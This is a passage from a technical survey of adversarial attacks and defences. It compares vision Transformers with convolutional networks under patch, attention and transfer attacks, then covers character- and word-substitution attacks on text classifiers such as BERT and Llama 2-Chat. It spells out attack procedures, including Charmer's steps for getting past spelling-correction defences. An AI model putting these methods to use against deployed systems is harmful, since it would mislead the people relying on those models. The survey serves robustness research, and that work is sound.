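| One image patch, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One image patch, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |

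The comparison at 250 pixels is the most informative because the number of changed pixels stays the same. DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50 when all of them are in one image patch, but better when the attacker can put them anywhere. DeiT-S also does better when the changes within one patch are few or faint, so its weakness is specific to strong, dense changes within a patch.

### Natural damage and adversarial patches

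In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) had already found a similar contrast between natural and adversarial damage. They trained ResNets with the same settings as DeiT models of similar size, and tested each pair only on images that both models classified correctly. They applied 15 kinds of natural corruption at the highest strength to randomly chosen image patches, and optimized adversarial patches for up to 10,000 gradient steps.

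| Altered image patches | DeiT-small error rate | ResNet-50 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 with natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| All 196 with natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |

In attention maps, DeiT gave little attention to corrupted image patches on the main object but shifted its attention toward adversarial patches. This ability to shift attention could help the model ignore corruption while also making it more vulnerable to adversarial patches.

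The position of an adversarial patch matters less for a vision Transformer than for a ResNet. On DeiT-tiny, the attack worked about equally well everywhere, while on ResNet-18 it worked best near the centre. ResNets were more vulnerable at the centre even when the main object was in a corner, so the fact that photographs usually have their subject in the centre does not explain the effect. An adversarial patch's success also depends on how it lines up with the token grid. When Gu and colleagues moved an adversarial patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-tiny in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 29.2% when they moved it by 16 pixels, onto the next image patch.

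The two studies report conflicting results for faint changes within one image patch. With a limit of about eight brightness steps, Gu and colleagues report attack success rates of 11.2% on DeiT-tiny and 2.9% on ResNet-18. The accuracies that Fu and colleagues report for the same two designs imply rates of about 20% and 37%, which would make ResNet-18 the more vulnerable of the two. The conflict could arise because the ResNets were trained differently or because Patch-Fool targeted the image patch estimated to be most sensitive.

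### How far attention is the cause

Attention maps alone cannot settle this, because the altered token may already have disrupted the model in some other way. Changing the attention mechanism itself provides better evidence.

Gu and colleagues did this by dividing the attention scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax, which makes it harder for one token to dominate. In the earlier example, where one token has 99% of the attention, a temperature of 2 lowers its share to about 42%. This smoothing made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. It hardly helped Swin, a vision Transformer that limits attention to local windows and was already about as robust to these patches as the convolutional networks.

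A comparison with MLP-Mixer also suggests that attention makes vision Transformers more vulnerable to patch attacks. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into the same kind of patches but combines them with learned weights that do not depend on the image, so an attacker cannot change those weights by altering a patch. One adversarial patch fooled it in 31.4% of cases, close to ResNet-50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's 61.5%.

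Attention probably explains only part of this weakness, though. When Gu and colleagues placed adversarial patches at random, without aligning them to the token grid, the success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the attacker's ability to fill a whole token. Training details also matter. On a ResNet-18, which has no attention, adding group normalisation to weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights, raised the attack success rate from 51.3% to 71.1%.

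Attacks that target attention directly have become stronger since then, but they do not settle the question of cause. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack that perturbs the whole image to minimize the overlap between the last layer's attention weights and the original ones. The attack needs no labels and does not depend on what the model's output is used for. A second version instead moves the image's final embedding away from the original.

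Whether attacking attention or the embedding works better depends on the task. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2/255, the attack on attention changed 86.4% of ViT-B/16's classifications, compared with 97.9% for the attack on the embedding and 99.9% for ordinary PGD with labels. The attack on attention did better when the task was to label every pixel. On a model built on DINOv2, with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, it reduced the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.450 to 0.010, while the attack on the embedding reduced it to 0.044. Attention may matter more for tasks that depend on where things are.

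Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, make a stronger claim about cause. They attack DETR, a model that finds and labels objects by passing the output of a convolutional network through a Transformer. Their loss ignores the detections and only pushes the attention scores of tokens on detected objects towards a chosen pattern. They tried four patterns:

- Equal attention to every token.
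- The original ranking in reverse.
- The original scores in random order.
- A single peak on the token that had the least attention.

With ten PGD steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the best of the four versions reduced DETR's detection score from 42.1 to 0.97 out of 100, and all four brought it below 3. On DINO-Swin-L, a detector that computes attention over only a few sampled points, the score fell from 56.8 to 1.44. The strongest earlier attack reduced it to 7.3.

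Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself. But the attack changes the image's pixels, and the Transformer computes both attention scores and values from features that the convolutional network extracts from those pixels. A perturbation strong enough to rearrange the scores probably damages the values too. Damaged values would also explain why four such different patterns all ruin detection. A more decisive test would swap the attention weights between the original and attacked images, running each image with the other's weights.

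### Sharper and flatter attention

If the problem is that one token dominates attention, models that spread attention more evenly should be more robust. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue this in *PatchGuard*, a paper on detecting defects and tumours in images. Averaging over many tokens dilutes a perturbation that attention would pass on unchanged if each token attended only to itself, so the attacker should need a larger perturbation to produce the same change.

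The mathematical argument for this is incomplete. It shows that an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs can be higher when attention is spread out, but this does not mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. The paper also sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens the model's last layer attended to, and found that PGD did less damage in the groups with broader attention. This is a correlation, and scans with broad attention may differ in other ways.

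The finding is consistent with smoothed attention, but spreading attention evenly is not safe in itself, since one of the patterns that ruined DETR's performance was perfectly equal attention. A model that has learned to rely on focused attention loses information when an attacker makes its attention uniform, so spreading attention is likely to help only if the model can still perform well with attention spread out.

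Differential attention is a recent design that makes attention sharper. It computes two sets of attention weights, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and uses $A_1 - \lambda A_2$, so that attention to irrelevant tokens cancels out. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that the subtraction can also amplify perturbations. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two sets, then

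$$\|\nabla (A_1-\lambda A_2)\|^2 = \|\nabla A_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|\nabla A_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\|\nabla A_1\|\|\nabla A_2\|\cos\theta$$

If two gradients have equal length and $\lambda$ has its usual starting value of 0.8, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as either one when they point the same way and 1.8 times as long when they point in opposite directions. In the trained models, the gradients often pointed in opposite directions.

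In models with a single attention layer, both faint perturbations and adversarial patches succeeded more often against differential attention than against standard attention. The size of the effect depended on $\lambda$ in a way that does not follow from the formula. On CIFAR-10 with an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, the attack success rate was 41% when $\lambda$ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95.

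Deeper models with differential attention resisted the smallest perturbations better than standard ones, but this advantage disappeared at an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255. Takahashi and colleagues explain the change with two limits on how a perturbation grows over $D$ layers, $a^D$ and $b^D$. For constant $a$ and $b$, whichever limit is smaller at one layer stays smaller at any depth, so the measured crossover is an empirical result that the formulas do not predict. The effect of differential attention is less clear in large pretrained models. On ImageNet, adversarial patches were about equally effective against CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and against its version with differential attention.

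### Patches for printing and wearing

An adversarial patch made for one image is of limited use outside a computer. Gu and colleagues found that theirs hardly transferred to other images or other models. A printed one has to work on many scenes, at different angles and in different light. The usual method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average loss over images $x$ and random transformations $\tau$:

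$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[L(S(x,p,\tau),\,y)\right]$$

Here $S$ rotates, resizes or changes the brightness of the adversarial patch $p$, then pastes it into the image. Patches that must work on any image rarely succeed when they cover only one token, so researchers usually test much larger ones.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned four vision Transformers to tell images with a person from images without one, then tried to make them miss people by adding simulated creases like those in clothing. The models missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. The model that missed 40.0% had the same architecture as one that missed 66.4%, but was pretrained on a larger image collection. The pretraining data may not be the only reason for the difference, because the attack ran for a different number of steps on each model.

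These figures are weak evidence of how the patches would work on real clothing. The adversarial patches took up 30% to 60% of the image size, and the team only pasted them in digitally. The team also didn't compare them with random patterns of the same size, so it is unclear how many people the models missed because of the adversarial pattern and how many because something large covered them.

An attacker may not need the target's weights either. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) describes a generator that creates realistic adversarial patches and uses a surrogate ResNet-50 to decide where to put them. The paper reports high success rates in making both convolutional networks and vision Transformers predict a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

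### Defending individual tokens

Adversarial training on faint perturbations gives some protection against adversarial patches, but much less than against the perturbations it targets. Fu and colleagues trained the smallest DeiT model this way. Its robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 41.8% under PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 2/255, but only from 4.0% to 22.5% when Patch-Fool altered one image patch. When Patch-Fool altered two patches, the trained model's accuracy was 6.3%.

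Other defences try to find the adversarial patch and neutralise it. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this inside the vision Transformer without retraining it. It turns each token's embedding into a probability distribution and measures how far this is from the average for clean images at the same position. It then alters the tokens furthest from the average with a random combination of operations, such as limiting their size or shrinking them towards a fixed point. Unlike certified defences, it does not guarantee robustness.

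An adversarial patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6%. With the defence, its accuracy under attack was 78.8%, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.4 percentage points. DINOv2's accuracy under attack was 7.2% without the defence.

These results call for caution. One table gives a top-5 accuracy of 100.3%, which is impossible, and three rows for an attack with one adversarial patch are identical to rows for an attack with several. According to the paper, the defence also needs to alter tokens covering at least half of the adversarial patch. But against two patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the paper sets the number of altered tokens to four, which cover at most 1,024 of the 3,200 pixels, or about a third.

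Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. It kept the adversarial patch's tokens statistically similar to clean ones and optimised the patch to survive all the random operations. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points from the clean level, to roughly 65%. The paper does not give the number of steps or restarts for this attack, so it is hard to judge how much further accuracy would fall with more of them.

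## Whether vision Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks

In 2021, several teams tested whether vision Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and they reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed mostly because they allowed perturbations of different sizes. When the whole image is perturbed, some vision Transformers do better against extremely small changes, but at the sizes researchers usually test, both kinds of model misclassify nearly every image unless they have had adversarial training. DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50 when Patch-Fool concentrated the changes in one image patch.

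### Results that favoured Transformers

Shao and colleagues compared publicly available models on 1,000 ImageNet images, taking each model as its developers had trained it. Under AutoAttack, the original vision Transformers (ViT) were well ahead of older convolutional networks at the smallest budget:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
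| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The lead does not extend to every Transformer. Swin-S did worse than ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of ResNet-50. PGD, a weaker attack, gave the wrong ranking, with 40.0% for Swin-S and 28.2% for the ResNet.

Shao and colleagues also compared models with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority gives a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change that answer. At an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had guaranteed correct answers on 39.7% of images and ResNet-50 on 26.8%. But even with a denoising network in front of each model, the noise alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 47.8%, compared with 64.8% for ViT-S/16.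 Part of the gap in guaranteed accuracy may therefore reflect tolerance of random noise.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also concluded that Transformers are more robust, but their results are mixed. They tested three ViTs, four hybrids with extra components for local detail, and three convolutional networks on 1,000 images that all ten models classified correctly. Under AutoAttack, averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, the smallest ViT did best. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, the ResNets did about as well as the largest ViT and better than ViT-B/16. The hybrids did best against FGSM. With a budget of 4/255, PGD made every model misclassify 98.4% to 100% of the images, and a convolutional network had the lowest error rate.

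### Larger budgets erase the lead

Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage for Transformers. They used an ε of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, or about 8 and 16 brightness steps. Their comparison included Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks pretrained on a large image collection. The CIFAR-10 results for 1,000 initially correct images were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
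|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 98.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 92.8% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

APGD reduced ViT-L-16's accuracy to zero, so the 1.2% it kept under PGD is not a sign of resistance. The BiT model's 85.2% accuracy under FGSM is even more misleading, because a multi-step attack with the same budget reduced it to zero.

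These results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues. The ImageNet budget of 0.062 is 62 times their smallest one, and their own models were already at zero under AutoAttack with an ε of 0.01. Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, followed the same models across a range of budgets, using PGD with 20 steps:

| Budget | ViT-B/16 error rate | ResNet-50 error rate |
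|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.1/255 | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3/255 | 63.6% | 86.3% |
| 1/255 | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 3/255 | 99.9% | 100% |

The gap is widest when the attack changes pixels by about a third of a brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. At one full step, the Transformer leads by two percentage points.

Benz and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool each model. Its average $L_2$ size was 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50. The Transformer required a perturbation about a quarter larger, but even that, spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by only a third of a brightness step.

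### The high-frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute any lead Transformers have to their relying less on high-frequency detail. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine edges and grain (high frequencies). Convolutional networks can learn fine patterns that correlate with the labels but mean little to a person, and an attacker can disturb these patterns with very small changes.

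To test this, the team created perturbations with PGD, filtered out some of their frequencies and added the rest to the images. With an ε of 0.01, the low frequencies alone left ResNet50-32x4d at 59.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 at 55.8%, so the two models were about equally sensitive to them. The high frequencies alone left the ResNet at 3.3% but ViT-B/16 at 33.4%. Because the team filtered the perturbations after creating them, the test shows which frequencies of an ordinary perturbation reduce accuracy. An attack that searched only among high-frequency perturbations might reduce both models' accuracy further.

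Results from hybrid models fit the explanation. Placing ResNet layers in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ε of 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%. Against high-frequency perturbations alone, at an ε of 0.01, the hybrid's accuracy was only 7.3%.

An experiment by Aldahdooh and colleagues also supports it, although the experiment had a different purpose. They saved attacked images as JPEG files, which discards much of the fine detail. After PGD with a budget of 4/255, this lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. The perturbations against ResNet-50 apparently depended on detail that JPEG removes. JPEG compression is still a poor defence, because ResNet-50's error rate was 85.4% when the attack took the compression into account.

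Sensitivity to fine detail can be only part of the explanation, because other evidence fits it less well. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that perturbations against ResNet were concentrated in the low frequencies, while those against ViTs covered the whole spectrum. They suggest that a model is more robust when an attack has to disturb a wider range of frequencies. This is hard to reconcile with their own JPEG result. In Shao and colleagues' test, MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention, was almost as sensitive to high-frequency perturbations as the ResNets, and its accuracy under them was 6.7%. Yet its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 was 34.5%, higher than DeiT-S's 30.2%.

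Benz and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and so can respond to a pattern wherever it appears. They trained small networks to tell an image with a vertical stripe in the middle from one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the convolutional network by drawing faint stripes all over the image, with a perturbation less than half as large as the one it needed for the Transformer. The task had only two training images, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how much it matters for photographs.

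### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the models differed in size, training data and training method. They compared DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (about 25 million). Both models trained on ImageNet alone for 100 passes and reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9% respectively.

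Under AutoAttack with an ε of 0.001, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. This 4.3-point lead is much smaller than DeiT-S's 17-point lead over ResNet50-32x4d in Shao and colleagues' study. At an ε of 4/255, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. After adversarial training, the two tied when ResNet-50 used the Transformer's activation function.

The training was not fully matched in the test without adversarial training. DeiT-S used a different optimiser from ResNet-50 and strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), while ResNet-50 used almost no augmentation. The remaining 4.3 points could come from the architecture or from these differences. Shao and colleagues defend their own choice by arguing that each model should have the training that works best for it, since a common recipe may suit some models better than others.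 This approach is sensible for choosing among finished models, but it cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

Shao and colleagues' results show how much training can affect robustness. They tested the ViT-B/16 architecture after three kinds of training. At an ε of 0.001, accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.4% for the DeiT version, 39.8% for the version pretrained on 14 million images, and 59.8% for a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. This range is wider than the gap between the pretrained version and the ResNets. More pretraining data probably does not explain these differences, since convolutional networks pretrained on up to 940 million images were no more robust than those without pretraining.

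Differences in training also explained a large gap in Bai and colleagues' test with visible patches of texture, which could cover up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after training with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods. CutMix helped more than the other method. It pastes part of one training image into another, which prepares a model for foreign patches.

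### Robustness to shifted data

Bai and colleagues found a clearer advantage for Transformers on unattacked images that differ from the training set. They used ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs; ImageNet-C, which contains images damaged by effects such as noise and blur; and Stylized-ImageNet, in which objects keep their shapes but lose their usual textures.

| Test | DeiT-S | ResNet-50, usual training | ResNet-50, best training found |
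|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 12.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 48.0 | 57.9 | 52.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 13.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |

Better training closed only part of this gap. Training a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs didn't help much either, and it scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 still reached 10.9%. The architecture therefore probably matters here.

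Reviews from 2026 agree with Bai and colleagues. Mondal and Jagtap write that early claims of superior robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained Transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise cites studies in which Transformers had no inherent advantage. Both rely on earlier experiments rather than new head-to-head tests. Mondal and Jagtap also write that ViT, DeiT and Swin lose accuracy faster than ResNets when an attack shifts the phase (the position of the peaks and troughs) of the wave patterns that make up an image. *EasyRobust* (2025), however, reports that Transformers do better than convolutional networks when both have had adversarial training.

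### Transfer between the two kinds of model

Even if both kinds of model are equally easy to fool, they may fail on different perturbations. Mahmood and colleagues measured this for every pair of models. They took $m = 1{,}000$ images that both models classified correctly, attacked model $i$ and counted how often model $j$ got the altered images wrong:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[C_j(A_i(x_k,y_k)) \neq y_k\right]$$

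Here $A_i$ is an attack on model $i$, and $C_j$ is the answer of model $j$. The team tried FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method, which adds up the gradients of successive steps so that the search keeps its general direction, and reported the highest rate of the three. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.031, some of the rates were:

| Built on | Fooled ViT-B-16 | Fooled BiT-M-R101x3 | Fooled ResNet-164 |
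|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 10.9% | 51.4% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 11.8% | 87.2% |

Adversarial examples built on the convolutional network BiT-M-R50x1 fooled the Transformer ViT-L-16 in 5.7% of cases on CIFAR-10, 15.5% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 11.8% on ImageNet. In the opposite direction, the rates were 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%. Aldahdooh et al., Benz et al. and Shao et al. also found that examples transfer better from Transformers to convolutional networks than the other way. Shao et al. attribute this to perturbations built on Transformers relying less on fine, high-frequency patterns. Such patterns tend to be specific to one model, so perturbations that rely less on them should work on more models.

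Differences in architecture alone cannot explain the low transfer rates. BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet examples rarely transferred from BiT-M-R50x1 to ResNet-164. Image size also affects transfer. On ImageNet, examples built on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16 89.1% of the time when it took 224-by-224-pixel images, but only 39.6% of the time when it took 512-by-512-pixel images.

Pretraining the surrogate also matters, according to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*. The team attacked ViT-L-16 through surrogates trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. ViT-L-16 kept 53.0% accuracy when the surrogate was a pretrained ViT-B-32, and 92.4% when the surrogate was a ViT-B-32 without pretraining. With a convolutional network as the surrogate, it kept 84.4%.

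### Attacking both kinds at once

Low transfer between the two kinds of model suggests defending with one of each and picking one at random for every image. Suppose an attacker builds examples that always fool the ImageNet version of ViT-L-16, and 26.3% of them also fool the BiT model. The attack then succeeds in about (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63% of cases, which seems to leave a robust accuracy of 37%.

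An attacker with the weights of both models can do better. Mahmood and colleagues' self-attention blended gradient attack takes repeated steps in the direction of the sign of

$$G = \alpha_{B}\nabla_x L_{B} + \alpha_{V}\,\phi \odot \nabla_x L_{V}$$

where $L_B$ and $L_V$ are the losses of the BiT model and the Transformer, $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_V$ are weights that the attacker chooses, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The map $\phi$ combines the attention weights of all layers and multiplies the result by the image. None of its values are negative, so it cannot reverse the Transformer's gradient at any pixel. It can only change which model prevails where their gradients disagree.

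The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of weights. On CIFAR-10, equal weights left the Transformer at 94.9% accuracy and the BiT model at 0.1%, probably because the BiT model's gradients were much larger and determined nearly every sign. With weights of 0.9998 for the Transformer and 0.0002 for the BiT model, the accuracies were 27.3% and 24.7%, an average success rate of 74.0%. The paper reports success rates of 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, though the ImageNet accuracies in its supplement imply 87.3%. A simpler attack did worse, but it lacked both the tuned weights and the attention map, so the comparison does not show whether the map helps.

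The pair of models was still much more robust than a single model against black-box attacks. Mahmood and colleagues tried RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The pair's robust accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. In a second attack, the attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training data and trained a surrogate Transformer on the pair's predictions. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. It classified 98.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the protection barely reduced accuracy.

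These gains may overstate the benefit of low transfer. Because the defence picks a model at random, the same query can get different answers, which could disrupt a search like RayS even if the two models shared most of their weaknesses. Repeating each query would reduce this effect. The attacker with training data used only one surrogate, but a stronger attacker could train a surrogate of each kind and combine their gradients.

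### Making examples from Transformers transfer

The measured transfer rates are lower bounds, since a better attack may transfer more often. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes the low rates to the attacks used. Ordinary attacks use only the last layer's classification token, but a classifier can make a prediction from the version of that token at each layer. The paper's method refines these tokens with information from the image patches, then attacks all the predictions together, as if one Transformer were a group of models. An example that fools the whole group is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the final layer.

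Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, change the gradient instead. They assume that extreme gradient values reflect features specific to the surrogate and make the search overfit to it. At each attack step, their method does the following:

1. It sends the gradient of the loss backwards through the surrogate and scales it by a constant factor in every layer.
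2. In each channel of the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, it finds the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients and the $k$ with the smallest, and sets those gradients to zero.
3. In the attention maps, it finds the extreme entries and sets their whole rows and columns to zero.
4. It updates the image with the sign of the gradient that reaches the pixels, as PGD does.

The method alters only the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with four surrogate Transformers, the method improved on the best earlier attack by an average of 8.8% against other Transformers and 6.2% against convolutional networks.

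Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, object that setting the largest gradients to zero is too drastic and ignores how layers interact. Their alternative, adaptive token tuning, improved on earlier transfer attacks by 10.1% on average. They report an average success rate of 58.3% against three convolutional networks with defences.

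Two methods from 2025 raise transfer further. *TESSER* smooths high-frequency noise out of the perturbation and gives more weight to tokens with strong activations, on the assumption that different models have similar gradients at the important parts of an image. Its success rates exceeded those of adaptive token tuning by 10.9% on convolutional networks and 7.2% on Transformers. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) strengthen the parts of a perturbation that exploit information shared by several models, especially middle and low frequencies, and suppress the parts tied to one surrogate. Both methods fit the idea that fine detail in a perturbation transfers poorly.

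Other methods modify the surrogate's forward pass. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) alters the surrogate's attention maps and token embeddings. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) varies the surrogate from step to step by making attention sparser and shuffling attention heads. It reports better transfer, including to vision-language models.

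*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, confirms that methods designed for vision Transformers transfer well from one Transformer to another. It also finds that an attack's success against normally trained models does not always predict its success against defended ones.

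## Attacks on text by replacing characters and words

Because text allows only discrete edits, most attacks try many edits and keep those that bring the model closer to an error. Many of these attacks need only black-box access.

### Four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide such an attack into four parts:

- A goal, such as any wrong label or one particular label.
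- Constraints on the edits, such as a maximum number of changed words.
- A transformation, which supplies candidate edits.
- A search method, which chooses the candidates to test and keep.

They rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts in a software library. Four well-known ones, which all aim for a wrong label, look like this:

| Attack | Constraints | Source of candidates | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
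| DeepWordBug | Edit distance | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters | Rank words, then edit greedily |
| TextFooler | Similar word and sentence vectors, same part of speech | Nearest words in a table of word vectors | Rank words, then edit greedily |
| BERT-Attack | Similar sentence vectors, number of changed words | Predictions of a language model | Rank words, then edit greedily |
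| Genetic attack | Share of changed words, similar word vectors, language-model score | Nearest words in a table of word vectors | Genetic algorithm |

The transformation and the constraints together determine which texts the attack may use. A text with $W$ words and $T$ possible substitutes for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word text with 50 substitutes per word has about $10^{34}$, far too many to test.

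An attack's success rate can depend more on which changes to the text are allowed than on the search method. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT on Yelp reviews. The same greedy search succeeded in 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of cases, depending on the dictionary of substitutes and the similarity check. Under the strictest of these settings, the success rates of ten search methods ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%. A new attack may therefore have a higher success rate just because its constraints are looser.

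### Character edits and the tokeniser

Character attacks swap neighbouring letters, or insert, delete or replace single ones. They can also use look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". A person usually still recognises the word, but the tokeniser may split it differently. Suppose a tokeniser always takes the longest piece that fits, and its vocabulary (invented for this example) contains "charming", "char", "ch", "ning", "ing" and every single character:

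| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| charming | charming |
| charning | char + ning |
| chraming | ch + r + a + m + ing |
| charming, with a Cyrillic "а" | ch + а + r + m + ing |

The embeddings of "char" and "ning" need not be related to praise, although later layers can sometimes recover the word from its pieces and the rest of the sentence. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that large language models tolerate severe damage to tokenisation and a lot of meaningless character noise. However, noise is a weaker test than an attack, as it is with images.

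Abad Rocamora and colleagues re-examined character attacks in 2024 with an attack called Charmer. A sentence of $l$ characters has $2l+1$ positions for an edit, one for each character and one for each gap between or around them. Charmer works as follows:

1. It puts a space at each position in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space. It then keeps the 20 positions where this lowers the margin most.
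2. At each of these positions, it tries every character that occurs in the dataset, as well as a deletion.
3. It keeps the edit that leaves the lowest margin.
4. It stops if the label has changed. Otherwise it repeats the process, up to 10 edits in all, or 20 for news stories.

For a film-review sentence of average length, choosing 20 positions reduces the candidates for each edit from about 12,000 to about 1,100, but choosing the positions takes about 210 extra queries.

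Charmer succeeded against BERT in 97% to 100% of cases on five datasets. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, it succeeded in 98.5% of cases with an average of 3.7 character edits, compared with 60.5% and 11.8 edits for the older DeepWordBug. A faster version of Charmer, which tests only one position per edit, succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 7B in 93.5% to 97.1% of cases on three datasets.

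These results contradict the earlier belief that spelling correction largely solves the problem. Tests of such defences had barred the attacker from editing a word twice, changing its first letter, changing its last letter, editing words of fewer than four letters, or using anything but lowercase English letters. Charmer succeeded in 0.96% of cases under all five rules against a defence that groups similar spellings before passing them to BERT. Its success rate rose to 98.1% when only the lowercase-letter rule was dropped, and to 88.9% when only the first-letter rule was dropped.

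A sentence may still be vulnerable even if every attack tried on it fails, so *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) tries to prove that no combination of up to $k$ character edits changes the label the model assigns.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces whole words. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights. To find the words that matter most, it deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct class $y$ falls:

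$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

If the deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. The attack then continues as follows:

1. It removes very common words, such as "the", from the ranking.
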